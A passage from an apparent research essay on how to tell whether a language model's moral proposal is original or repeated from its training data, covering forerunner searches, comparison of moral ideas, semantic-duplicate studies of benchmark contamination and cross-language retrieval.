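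The resulting bias could go in either direction. Obscure ideas may have just as many forerunners, but nobody has looked for them. Or famous ideas may be unusually likely to have forerunners, because an idea that appeals to many people is also one that many people could think of.

A fairer test would take moral claims at random from, say, the philosophy journals of 1980, and search equally hard for a forerunner of each. The researchers would have to decide in advance how close a match had to be. They would also have to accept some failed searches as evidence of novelty, because the view can't be tested if every failure is blamed on the search.

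### What finding a forerunner proves

If moral ideas almost always have forerunners, finding one is very weak evidence that a model repeated an idea from its training corpus instead of working it out. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose we think the two are equally likely before we search, and that our search finds every forerunner in the corpus. A repeated idea must have a forerunner there. If 95 per cent of the ideas that models work out for themselves also have one, finding a forerunner raises the probability of repetition from 50 per cent to only about 51 per cent (1 ÷ 1.95). If forerunners were less common, finding one would be stronger evidence. With a figure of 20 per cent instead of 95, the probability would rise to about 83 per cent (1 ÷ 1.2).

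The same applies to human authors. Morandín-Ahuerma speculates that Foot and Thomson must have read Engisch and Welzel, but he offers little evidence beyond the similarity of the cases. Foot's text suggests that she instead arrived at the tram case by adjusting the example of the pilot. Karelitz arrived at his arrow case by comparing it with an older Jewish ruling against handing over a hostage. But if an article from the 1990s also discussed a nine-year-old who wanted to keep her feeding tube visible, it would be reasonable to suspect that Claude had drawn on it.

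A forerunner does not make an idea worthless either. Merton observed that scientists find it painful to learn that their best work is "only" a rediscovery. But he complained that earlier writers on multiple discovery had repeated the idea for more than a century without developing it. Foot did develop her idea, and philosophers still argue about the contrast she drew. The nearest forerunner of standing-to-be-wrong would likewise be a starting point for asking what Claude added. If that forerunner turns out to be dignity of risk, the best candidates for what Claude added are the staged extension and the separation from clinical risk.

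## When two texts state the same moral idea

After a search returns passages, someone has to decide whether any of them states the idea, and the four views disagree on how to do this. Those who trust only exact matching require the same words. Those who compare meanings accept a paraphrase but have to decide how close it must be. Those who follow patent practice require a single document that contains every element of the idea. Those who expect almost every moral idea to have a forerunner tend to accept any older text that uses the same main concepts, which makes their expectation easy to confirm.

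### Four parts to compare

Two texts can agree about one part of a moral idea and disagree about another, so a single verdict of "same" or "different" doesn't show where they agree and where they differ. It helps to compare separately what each text claims, what reasons it gives, which cases the claim covers, and how strongly the claim binds people.

Opponents of the death penalty show why all four matter. One objects that courts convict innocent people, and another that the state has no right to kill anyone. They make the same claim, but a court that made no mistakes would satisfy only the first. An opponent who allows an exception for treason in wartime is making a narrower claim. Someone who says only that judges should hesitate before passing a death sentence asks much less of them than a ban would.

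To judge whether two texts state the same moral idea, an ethicist usually needs to compare their reasons as well as their claims, because the reasons determine which objections apply. A patent examiner compares only the elements of the claim, which is enough for a mousetrap because it works the same way whatever its inventor believed.

### The forerunners that Claude named

Perske (1972), in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, set out the principle of dignity of risk after visiting Sweden and Denmark. The title uses the ordinary term of the time for people with intellectual disabilities. In Stockholm, he found clubs whose members had to learn to reach the city centre alone. Club leaders sometimes took a group to an unfamiliar district and left them to find their own way home. In Örebro, a 19-year-old man was operating a punch press that could have crushed his hand. Perske wrote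 that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety", and argued that too much protection stunts people's development and lowers them in their own eyes and in other people's.

Perske's examples already include an extension in stages, which had looked like something Claude might have added. In the Swedish town of Flen, people moved from an institution to a supervised hostel, and later to flats where they lived alone. But these were steps in a training programme, and Perske didn't describe them as a formal entitlement.

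He also limited the risk people should have to a "fair and prudent share", matched to what they could manage, and the foremen he met expected their workers to be safe. His claim is more about exposure to ordinary danger than about a right to choose badly, and what a person may do depends partly on how great the danger is.

Claude's proposal is supposed to differ on that last point, but its text is inconsistent. In the Hastings Bioethics Forum comment, Claude wanted doctors to judge a child's standing independently of clinical risk, then gave the child low standing on "something statistically dangerous". If danger lowers the child's standing, the two judgements aren't independent, and the proposal is closer to Perske's than it first appears. An investigator has to choose a reading of the proposal before comparing it with other texts.

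Joel Feinberg's 1980 essay on children's right to an open future mostly puts the future adult's freedom ahead of the child's present choices. Murdoch (2014), in *Re-defining an Open Future*, quotes it at length. Feinberg held that children have "rights-in-trust", which adults must save for them until they are old enough to use them. An infant can't exercise religious freedom, for example, but adults can violate it in advance. Feinberg wrote that protecting the future adult often requires "preventing his free choice now". Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, applies this to medicine, where parents may make a child go to the dentist and may refuse a child's request for sterilisation.

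Another of Feinberg's sentences sounds much more like Claude. At each stage of growing up, he wrote, the child plays "an ever-greater role in the creation of his own life". A search by meaning could easily match this with an entitlement that grows in stages. But Feinberg was explaining how people can shape their own character when they would seem to need a character already to do so. His answer was that the self forms gradually and the child contributes more at each stage. In that sentence he describes how children develop and doesn't claim that they have a right to make mistakes.

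| Part | Standing-to-be-wrong | Dignity of risk (Perske) | Open future (Feinberg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Children have a formal, growing entitlement to make mistakes | People with intellectual disabilities should face a normal share of risk | Adults must keep a child's options open until the child can choose |
| Reasons | Assent seems to give children a say but never constrains doctors | Overprotection damages dignity and development | The future adult's autonomy needs protection now |
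| Cases | Children's medical treatment | Travel, work, housing and relationships | Schooling, religion and medical care |
| How strongly it binds | Doctors may override it, but must show the override as a loss | Only as far as the risk is reasonable for that person | It can override the parents' wishes and the child's own |

Neither earlier text states the whole proposal. Perske's reasons are the closest, because he also thought that protecting people could deny them respect. Feinberg discusses the same cases, but someone could start from his claim and argue against standing-to-be-wrong.

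Even that depends on how we read Feinberg. Millum (2014) distinguishes three versions of the right in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*. The strong version protects every option that an adult could rightfully choose, as far as feasible. The moderate version protects a reasonable range of options, and the weak version protects only the child's development into someone who can choose. Millum finds support in Feinberg's essay for the strong and moderate versions. The strong version would count against any mistake that closed off an option. The weak version could support standing-to-be-wrong, if children learn to choose by sometimes choosing badly.

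Millum also attacks the reasoning behind the right. He argues that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A young child isn't yet autonomous, so there is no autonomous decision to respect, and the autonomy the child will have as an adult can't supply one. This is a serious problem for Feinberg, but it doesn't affect Claude's complaint that assent is an empty gesture. The two ideas therefore have different weaknesses, which is further evidence that they are different ideas.

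An essay that Claude didn't name may be a closer forerunner. *Circumscribed Autonomy*, on the philosopher Hugh LaFollette's website, argues that we should give children a say in important matters and treat them in some respects as if they were already autonomous. It contrasts this with the standard view, on which adults look after children's interests and give no weight to their choices. The essay's position is a reason to take a child's refusal seriously today, though having a say is less than being entitled to be wrong.

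### A child at a well and a child in a pond

A researcher can also match two texts too readily because they describe the same scene. Mencius, a Chinese philosopher of the fourth century BC, imagined someone suddenly seeing a child about to fall into a well. He said that anyone would feel alarm and pity, and not because they wanted to please the parents, impress the neighbours or avoid hearing the child cry. He concluded that everybody has the beginnings of benevolence.

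In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it means getting muddy clothes. His principle is that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He argued that this holds no matter how far away the victims are or how many other people could help, so people in rich countries ought to give far more to famine relief.

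A program that compares meanings might well rate the Mencius and Singer passages as similar, since both describe an onlooker and a small child in danger from water. But Mencius was making a claim about human nature, and he didn't say whether the onlooker saves the child. If many people felt nothing at the well, he would be wrong, but Singer's principle could still be right. It could also be true that everyone would feel pity but has no duty to send money abroad.

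In a passage about good government, Mencius added that people who fully develop their compassion can care for everyone "within the four seas". This sounds closer to Singer, but Mencius was describing what such a character makes possible. He didn't say that a stranger's distance is morally irrelevant.

A quick way to check a suspected match is to see whether objections to one text also apply to the other. *Exploring Ethics* (Cahn 2024), a textbook anthology, puts Singer's essay under world hunger and follows it with a reply from Travis Timmerman. Philosophers have often objected that Singer asks too much. That objection doesn't apply to Mencius, because he didn't ask anyone to give money.

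Singer's essay also contains two principles that differ mainly in how much they demand. The stronger one requires us to give until giving more would harm us as much as it helped others. The weaker one lets us stop once giving more would mean sacrificing anything morally significant. An earlier author might have stated one without the other, so "Singer's idea" is too vague a description to search for.

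### Did Adam Smith discover the trolley problem?

In his 1969 essay *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, the historian Quentin Skinner argued that historians who set out to trace a doctrine tend to find it in any early writer who said something vaguely similar. Some had credited Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer, with a theory of the separation of powers because of a few remarks about rulers and lawmakers, although the debates that produced that theory came long after his death. Skinner proposed that we can't say a writer meant something if he could never have accepted it as a correct description of what he meant.

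A recent claim about Adam Smith is a good test of the warning. In a 2023 article for the American Institute for Economic Research, the economist Michael Munger argued that Smith both discovered and solved the trolley problem. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith imagined a European who hears that an earthquake has killed a hundred million people in China. The man says the proper things and sleeps soundly, though he would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger the next day. Yet he would never sacrifice those people to save the finger. Smith asked why our actions can be so generous when our feelings are so selfish.

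Munger turns this into a trolley case. A hundred million people are on the track ahead and your little finger is stuck on the side track, so you can save them by losing the finger. This somewhat resembles Foot's tram case, because someone has to choose between a small loss and a large one. But the claims and reasons are quite different. Foot asked why steering the tram seems right when framing an innocent man seems monstrous. Smith's man has an easy choice, and the loss is his own. Smith wanted to explain the man's motive, which he thought was conscience and the love of what is honourable in our own characters.

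Munger's version also changes what the man does. Smith asked whether he would "sacrifice" the hundred million, which suggests causing their deaths. In Munger's version, they die if he does nothing. That difference is central to the trolley problem, which the Prindle Institute's *Utilitarianism, United Healthcare, and the Trolley Problem* describes as part of an argument that utilitarianism can't capture our distinction between acts and omissions. If someone can retell Smith's example with an omission instead of an act and not notice the change, the example probably wasn't about that distinction.

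In a 2024 essay for Econlib, Pierre Lemieux takes up Munger's claim and says he thinks Smith's solution points to the difference between killing people and letting them die. He concedes that "Smith did not express it that way". This is a large concession, because the passage contrasts a man who hears about deaths he couldn't have prevented with a man who could choose to cause them, and neither is simply letting people die.

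The claim fails by Skinner's limit. Smith could have accepted that he was explaining why selfish people behave decently, but he could hardly have accepted that he was explaining when we may kill one person to save five. If anything, the passage is closer to Singer's pond example, because it compares a small loss to oneself with a terrible loss to distant strangers. But Smith was explaining a choice he thought everyone would make, while Singer was asking people to change how they live.

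### Why some loose matching is necessary

If we applied Skinner's warning too strictly, we would find hardly any forerunners. Karelitz, the Talmud scholar who wrote about deflecting an arrow, had never heard of the trolley problem, so a search that required the same scene, vocabulary and purpose would reject him. But he could have accepted that he was contrasting handing someone over to be killed with turning a danger away from many people towards one. Under a sensible reading of Skinner's warning, Karelitz is therefore a forerunner but Smith is not.

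A search also has to start with loose criteria, because an investigator can't compare the parts of a text that the search never found. The investigator can then judge the candidates strictly. Even those that fail may be worth reading. Perske's article doesn't contain standing-to-be-wrong, but anyone designing such an entitlement could learn from how the foremen it describes prepared people for dangerous work.

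How strictly to judge whether two texts state the same idea depends partly on which kind of novelty is in question. What earlier authors meant matters more for whether the idea is new to humanity than for whether a model could have picked it up from its training corpus. A text may be the source of an idea it doesn't state. For example, a reader could take Feinberg's remark about an "ever-greater role" as the starting point for an entitlement he never proposed, and a model might do something similar.

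### Programs that compare ideas

Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, built a program that compares ideas in parts, which they call facets. Their Idea Novelty Checker takes a research idea, collects papers by searching both for keywords and for passages that resemble the whole idea, and uses embeddings to pick the 100 closest. A language model then ranks these by how well they match the idea's purpose, method, evaluation and field of application, and the program keeps the top ten. The model uses the titles and abstracts of those ten, along with 15 examples judged by experts, to classify the idea as novel or not.

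An idea counts as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in purpose, method or evaluation, or if it combines these in a new way or applies them in a new field. This is a generous standard, similar to the one-document rule in patent law but without the later check for obviousness. Standing-to-be-wrong would probably pass just because it applies dignity of risk to children's medicine.

Shahid and colleagues tested the program on 58 ideas that were not novel. It correctly judged 52 of them when it ranked papers using the facets, but only eight when it ranked them by general relevance and six when it used embeddings alone. The lists with and without the facets shared about eight of their ten papers, so the verdict often seems to have depended on one or two papers.

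But a program that called every idea unoriginal would have scored 58 out of 58 on this test. On a mixed set of 32 ideas, the checker agreed with the experts on 26, or about 81 per cent, and the best competing program agreed with them on 25. The researchers also acknowledge that the checker may have had an advantage, because the people who judged the test ideas had supplied the examples in its instructions.

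Two of the researchers each labelled 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel. Their agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then judged a partly new set of ideas without the middle category, using only the papers supplied, and agreement rose to 0.68. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one of them had overlooked a detail in a paper. The two researchers had written the definition of novelty together, so ethicists who don't share a definition would probably agree less.

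The facets would need to change for moral ideas. Purpose and method could become the problem an author sees and the remedy proposed. Ethics has no close equivalent of an experiment's evaluation, so reasons and strength would have to replace that facet. Nobody appears to have built a program that compares moral ideas this way.

### Matching moral considerations

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* comes closer to the task because it compares moral content directly. It compares rubrics written by people with rubrics written by models for a set of dilemmas called MoReBench. Each rubric lists the points a good answer should make, and the researchers wanted to know which points were the same.

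They compared the points using embeddings, after removing the opening verb from each one so that "identifies the people affected" and "lists the people affected" would look alike. They kept words such as "not" and "should". They then gave GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, each promising pair along with the dilemma and both rubrics, and had it label the two points "matched", "nearby" or neither. Across 100 dilemmas, it labelled 5,181 pairs "matched" or "nearby".

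The researchers next checked whether an answer to the dilemma satisfied each point in the pair. If two points are the same, an answer that satisfies one should also satisfy the other.

| Cosine similarity of the pair | Pairs | Answers satisfying the human point | Answers satisfying the model's point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 275 | 89.1% | 93.1% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 792 | 84.2% | 90.5% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 2,391 | 80.5% | 88.4% |
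| 0.60 to 0.70 | 1,400 | 80.4% | 89.5% |
| Below 0.60 | 323 | 78.6% | 90.7% |

In 887 pairs, or 17 per cent, the answer satisfied one point but not the other. Even among the most similar pairs, this happened in 25 of 275. The model doing the checking probably got some of these cases wrong. But the researchers also found that the human points often had extra conditions. A person might require an answer to deal with an issue "honestly", or to say how it affects the conclusion, where the model's version required only a mention. Two points can therefore have a high similarity score even when one requires more than the other.

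The table also shows what a fixed cut-off would miss. In another part of the study, the researchers treated two points as different if their similarity was below 0.70. A third of the pairs the judge accepted (1,723) fall below that cut-off. Some may be only "nearby", because the published counts combine the two labels. The true share of missed matches could also be higher, because the judge was given only pairs selected using the embeddings.

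The study counted a consideration as unique to the models or to the people only if no counterpart reached the 0.70 cut-off and GPT-5.4, working separately from the full rubrics, also listed it as unique. This check should have removed many false claims of uniqueness, though not those where the embeddings and the judge made the same mistake. The researchers warn that embeddings are not sensitive to moral concepts and that the judge may not match moral content precisely.

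A moral argument should be harder to match than these points, most of which are a single sentence about a shared dilemma. Two essays on children's assent may use different cases, give different reasons and include pages of other material. But an essay's author usually explains what they mean, so the judge has less to guess than with a one-line criterion.

### Asking ethicists

The most direct way to test whether "the same moral idea" has a stable meaning would be to have ethicists independently rate pairs of passages, without showing them names or dates or telling them which passages AI wrote. They would score the claim, reasons, cases and strength separately before deciding whether the two passages state the same idea.

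The pairs would need to include difficult ones, such as Mencius with Singer, Smith with Foot, a claim with its denial, and one claim with two different justifications. Some should state the same idea in very different words. Old-fashioned prose would reveal which passage came first, so the researchers might have to rewrite both in plain modern English. That could remove the differences they wanted to test, so a second group of raters should rate the originals.

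If the ethicists largely agreed, their ratings could be used to test embeddings and LLM judges, which also make errors. If they agreed about the parts but not the overall verdict, an investigator could report that Perske shares some of Claude's reasons and Feinberg shares its cases, and leave readers to decide how much overlap makes an earlier text a forerunner. If they couldn't agree even about the parts, better search software wouldn't help, because there would be no accepted answer to find.

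## How often a search misses the same argument in other words or another language

A search for a moral argument can miss a passage that makes the same argument with new examples or in German, because the passage may share hardly any words with the query. Nobody appears to have measured how many such restatements these searches miss. The closest study, by Spiesberger and colleagues, searched for programming problems and puzzles.

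### Test problems in disguise

Companies compare language models using fixed sets of test problems, called benchmarks. A model that has trained on a problem has an unfair advantage, so companies try to remove benchmark problems from their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues suspected that reworded versions of many problems remained.

They count a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test problem if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the problem. In one test problem, the task is to find the largest amount by which 0s outnumber 1s in any stretch of a string of 0s and 1s. In a training example, the task is to find the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. Replacing each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1 turns the string problem into the list problem. For example, the string 1000110 becomes −1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, and the largest sum is 3.

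The definition works in only one direction. A solution to the list problem also solves the string problem, but a program that handles only 0s and 1s can't add up other numbers. Patent examiners are stricter about general statements, because an earlier document has to contain every element of the claim. Suppose an old essay argued that people should be free to make mistakes that mostly harm themselves. Under Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, it might count as a duplicate of standing-to-be-wrong if a reader needed no further insight to get from one to the other, but a patent examiner would object that the essay never mentions children or doctors.

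The researchers computed embeddings for a random 1 per cent of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, keeping its mix of sources, and for all the data from later training stages. Those stages used about 2 million requests with answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse replies, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The researchers compared each test problem with roughly 350 million texts.

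In each of five datasets, the researchers considered only the 0.1 per cent of texts most similar to the problem. From these they took either the closest 100 or a random 100. Google's LLM Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text was a duplicate, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the ones Flash had accepted.

| Benchmark | Contents | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 beginners' tasks in Python | A duplicate of every task |
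| CodeForces | 468 competition programming problems | A duplicate of 75.9% of problems |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 logic grid puzzles | Word-for-word copies of at least 49.5%, few reworded ones |
| MuSR | 250 murder mysteries | No duplicates |

Reading further down the list of matches finds many more duplicates. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4 per cent of CodeForces problems, but the judge found at least one duplicate in the top 100 for 75.9 per cent. A person who checked only the closest match would therefore have missed a duplicate for more than three in five of the problems that had one in the top 100. Neither percentage measures the search's recall, because nobody knows how many duplicates the whole corpus contains.

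A high similarity score doesn't prove that a pair is a duplicate. Between 15 and 40 per cent of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 weren't duplicates, although almost no pairs below 0.35 were.

A language model sorted the confirmed pairs of CodeForces duplicates by type. In 63.2 per cent of them, the problem statements were different but called for the same algorithm. Only 9.9 per cent were the same problem reworded in the same language. Among moral arguments, a duplicate of the first type would be an argument about soldiers or prisoners that uses the same reasoning as Claude's argument about children.

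### Why the standard filters fail

Spiesberger and colleagues then ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed, to see how many each would remove.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| A shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| A shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
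| Every filter tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The filters fail because they compare wording. The string problem and the list problem have no 13-gram in common, so a search for shared 13-grams can't match them. The researchers reviewed the filters used for nine model releases, and only Gemini 2.5's documentation mentions a check on meaning, though it doesn't describe the method.

The filters would probably catch a higher percentage of duplicates in an unfiltered corpus than the table shows. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data for benchmark problems, so the remaining duplicates were disproportionately ones that such filters miss.

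Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that AI developers should share a small model trained to recognise semantic duplicates. They trained two such models on their judge's labels. In a held-out set, the models found 84 and 89 per cent of the pairs that the judge had labelled as duplicates. A model trained this way also learns the judge's mistakes.

### The judge's mistakes

The researchers measured those mistakes by labelling 190 pairs by hand and having the judge label pairs of each type ten times. The table shows how often the judge was wrong about whether a pair should count as a duplicate.

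| How the training example relates to the test problem | Is it a duplicate? | CodeForces errors | MBPP errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same wording | Yes | 0% missed | 0% missed |
| The same problem in other words | Yes | 0% missed | 3.5% missed |
| A more general problem that includes it | Yes | 30.4% missed | 16.5% missed |
| Only part of the problem | No | 4.3% accepted | 5.5% accepted |
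| A shared technique | No | 0% accepted | Not tested |
| Unrelated | No | 0% accepted | 4.5% accepted |

The judge recognised plain rewordings very well but did much worse when the training example was more general than the test problem. General principles are common in ethics, so a judge with the same weakness could miss many possible sources of a specific proposal.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only a hundredth of the pretraining corpus, the judge read at most 100 candidates per dataset for each problem, and the judge missed real duplicates more often than it accepted false ones.

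That last reason is weaker than it sounds, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false duplicates when nearly all the candidates are false. This hardly matters for MBPP, where the judge accepted about 40 per cent of the sampled candidates, far more than a false-alarm rate of around 5 per cent could produce. The CodeForces result is less secure, because with 100 candidates from each of five datasets for each of 468 problems, the judge would have assessed about 234,000 pairs, and the researchers confirmed only 1,150 duplicates. A false-alarm rate of one in 200 would produce about that many without a single real duplicate, and a check on 23 unrelated pairs is too small to rule out a rate that low. Gemini 3 Pro presumably removed many of the false duplicates, but the published error rates are for the first judge. The true CodeForces figure is probably higher than 75.9 per cent, because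 the researchers searched so little of the corpus, but it could be lower.

### Whether disguised copies teach a model anything

A restatement that had no effect on a model is unlikely to be the source of its idea. To test for such an effect, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates they had made themselves. For the murder mysteries, they had another model write new stories around the same underlying logic. They added four such duplicates of each of 125 mysteries to a training set of 10,000 examples, a rate based on what they had found for MBPP.

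After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 percentage points higher on 125 other mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates. Part of Olmo 3's lead came from its comparison model getting worse. In a separate experiment, training on texts that merely had similar embeddings barely changed the scores. Unlike with the mysteries, training on reworded logic puzzles hardly helped, and the most heavily altered puzzles lowered accuracy by more than 8 points.

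The model also improved on the other mysteries, though it had seen no version of them, so it must have learned something about the type of puzzle. A model that had read many arguments exposing some right as empty might likewise apply the pattern to children's assent. An investigator looking for a single forerunner could then read every passage in the corpus about children's assent and find no source for Claude's criticism.

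### How a search crosses languages

A multilingual embedding program gives a passage and its translation similar lists of numbers, so an English query can find a German text directly. Training the program on sentences paired with their translations helps produce this similarity. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that earlier systems built word embeddings for each language separately and then mapped one set onto another.

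An investigator can instead translate the query into each language, which takes little work but limits the search to one translator's choice of words. Translating the whole corpus into English takes far more work, but lets the investigator use any English search tool.

Nehrdich and Keutzer (2026), in *MITRA*, looked for parallel passages in Buddhist literature, which survives mainly in Sanskrit, Pāli, Chinese and Tibetan. These texts are about as close to moral and philosophical writing as research on cross-language search gets. Their program translates all the documents into English, joins neighbouring sentences into overlapping passages, and uses embeddings to find similar ones. Where several matches lie close together, it goes back to the original languages and pairs the sentences one by one. This last step removes many false matches, which are a serious problem in such repetitive literature.

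The method produced 1.74 million sentence pairs. In a sample of 100, 73 matched perfectly, 16 mostly matched and 11 were wrong. These figures measure how reliable the matches are, but not how many parallels the program missed. Many of the passages are also translations of one another, so they follow the same order and use the same images, which two philosophers who reach the same conclusion independently have no reason to do.

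Researchers disagree about whether it is better to search across languages directly with a multilingual model or to translate the texts first. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (Goworek and Özyiğit, 2025) reports that embedding models trained for cross-language search consistently beat word matching, especially for languages with little training data and pairs that use different scripts, and that these models gain little from translated documents. But *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier comparison in which the best multilingual model did worse than two methods that searched English translations, one of them the word-matching method BM25. An investigator tracing a single moral idea can easily try both approaches.

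### How much a search finds across languages

In *MLAIRE*, Jang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 33 search programs on short passages that exist in many languages. Each query was a question about one passage, and the program had to find that passage in every language. The table shows the share of versions that four of the programs found in their top 20 results with 12 languages, and in their top 200 with 122 languages.

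| Program | 12 languages | 122 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 93.8% | 73.8% |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 95.6% | 63.3% |
| multilingual-e5-small | 49.2% | 21.4% |
| BM25 (word matching) | 13.9% | 5.2% |

Spiesberger and colleagues used llama-embed-nemotron-8b, so their search could probably recognise duplicates in widely used languages, but only 1.6 per cent of the CodeForces pairs and 1 per cent of the MBPP pairs were in different human languages. One pair included a Chinese instruction to sort a dictionary by its values, with a line of Python underneath. The Python, which is the same in any language, must have made the match easier, and a Chinese essay on children's consent would contain no such code.

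BM25 found the version in the query's own language 98.6 per cent of the time in the 12-language test. But it fails across languages because an English question and a Thai passage, for example, share almost no words.

Even the good results come from an easy task. The 12-language collection has only 2,880 passages, the versions of each passage are all faithful translations, and each question is about something stated in the passage.

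Patents were harder to find. In *ChemCLIR-Bench*, Astaraki, Khodadad and colleagues (2026) searched chemical patents in five languages with eight embedding models, using some queries written to avoid the patent's own wording. The best model put the right patent in its top ten for 72 per cent of queries when the query and patent were in the same language, and 53 per cent when they weren't. To find the right patent for 80 per cent of queries, a person would have had to read 36 results per query when the languages matched and 121 when they didn't. Another model, e5-large-instruct, fell from 73 to 9 per cent on one set of patents.

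The results for German were particularly bad. With English queries, the best model found 69 per cent of the English patents in its top ten but only 18 per cent of the German ones. Some language pairs had very few queries, so the exact figure for any one pair is unreliable. English documents may also have filled most of the ten places. Jang and colleagues found that many programs rank a passage in the query's language above its translations, so searching the German documents separately would probably help. The eight models were all fairly small, and larger ones might do better. But the collections held only 23,787 and 11,315 documents, while a search of a training corpus has to pick out a German passage from billions.

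Peng and colleagues organised a competition that comes closer to tracing an idea in ordinary language. Given a social media post, a program had to find an earlier fact-check of the same claim, sometimes in another language. One German post said that anyone who votes accepts foreign administration, and that a turnout below 50 per cent would end an "occupier statute". The matching fact-check addressed the claim that Germany is an occupied country, which the post implies but never states.

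*Duluth at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a simple competition entry that scores texts by the words they share, giving rare words more weight. It did fairly well, putting a correct fact-check in the top ten for 69 per cent of test posts, but ranked only 23rd out of 28. Posts about the news often name a person or a place, which helps word matching, while arguments about consent or punishment have fewer such clues.

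The organisers also found that their answer key was incomplete. A check of 87 posts turned up many correct matches that nobody had recorded, especially between languages. Anyone who measures recall using matches that people happened to notice will have the same problem.

### What a model can carry from one language to another

Missing a German text matters more if models can use in English what they read in German. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, studied this transfer with Arabic. They trained four small models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, then tested them on the English originals.

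| Model | Accuracy without the Arabic questions | Accuracy with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Two methods that use a model's behaviour in English to detect leaked questions mostly missed them. One looks for suspiciously confident predictions, and it did no better than chance on MMLU for any model.

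The experiment had no comparison group trained on Arabic questions from outside the test, so some of the improvement may have come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions. Gemma's final score was only slightly above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On a second test, in which the model reads a passage before answering, the effects were mixed, and Mistral's score fell sharply at the highest dose.

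Other researchers have found transfer in the opposite direction. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which models trained on an English test also got inflated scores on its translations. Given both results, it is reasonable to treat a German essay as a possible source of an English answer. The results don't show how often such transfer happens in models that weren't trained on the test questions.

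### Searching for Engisch in English

An English search for early versions of the trolley problem could easily miss Karl Engisch's 1930 German sentence about a railway switchman. Searching for "trolley problem" wouldn't match it, because Engisch wrote decades before philosophers used that name. Searching for a German translation of the term would mostly return recent articles about Philippa Foot and self-driving cars.

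The investigator has to describe the situation instead, perhaps as "a railway switchman diverts a train so that fewer people die", which in German could be "ein Weichensteller lenkt einen Zug um, damit weniger Menschen sterben". An exact-match search for that German sentence would almost certainly find nothing. A search for documents that contain both "Weichensteller" and "Menschenleben" (human lives), or an embedding search restricted to German text, has a better chance.

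Even then, the embedding of the passage around Engisch's sentence would mostly reflect criminal law, so the investigator should also try a query about whether a good purpose can justify an act that endangers life. The results from chemical patents suggest reading well past the first ten matches.

None of this would find Karelitz, because he wrote about an arrow. To find him, a query would have to leave out the railway and describe someone turning a danger away from many people towards one. A query that general would also return discussions of floods, epidemics and wartime bombing, and somebody would have to read them.

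A search also misses an argument if the text containing it is not in the collection. Yoneda and colleagues built search indexes for several languages, and their English corpus has 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 169 billion for Japanese and 38.3 billion for Chinese. These sizes reflect both the researchers' choices and what was available, but an investigator using these indexes would search about 36 times as much English as Chinese. Many older books are in no such collection. Nehrdich and Keutzer note that only about 10 per cent of the digitally available Chinese Buddhist texts have an English translation, so an English-only search would miss most of that tradition's moral thought.

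### How far the coding results carry over

The share of programming problems with duplicates is almost useless for estimating the share of moral ideas with forerunners. Beginners' programming tasks rely on a few standard techniques, so thousands of people write nearly the same program. Within CodeForces, easier problems were more likely to have a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates for every MBPP task but for none of the murder mysteries, and the share for moral ideas could fall anywhere in between.

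Word filters should fail here too, since their failure depends only on whether a restatement keeps the wording. Searchers will probably also need to read far down the list of results.

The judge's error rates would probably be higher for moral arguments than they were for code. A person who doubts the judge can run the code, but a moral argument has no single solution to match. The researchers could also check the judge against firm hand labels, whereas people could dispute the labels for moral arguments.

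### A blind test with planted arguments

Researchers could measure how often a search misses restatements of a moral argument by planting some in a corpus and counting how many a searcher finds. Nehrdich and Keutzer tested their program in a similar way, by hiding known matches among 400,412 other sentences in four languages.

The organisers would start with a few hundred moral arguments, some of them little known. They would give several ethicists an outline of each argument's claim, reasons, cases and strength, and ask them to write it up independently, using their own examples. If the ethicists saw a finished essay, they would tend to copy its phrases. Translators would put some versions into languages such as German, Hindi and Yoruba. Other ethicists, who hadn't seen the outlines, would check that the versions still stated the same idea.

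The organisers would then add these texts to the search index of an open corpus, which doesn't require training a new model. Some would be short essays, and others a paragraph inside a long article on something else. The organisers would also add decoys, such as a text that denies the argument or one that tells the same story with a different moral.

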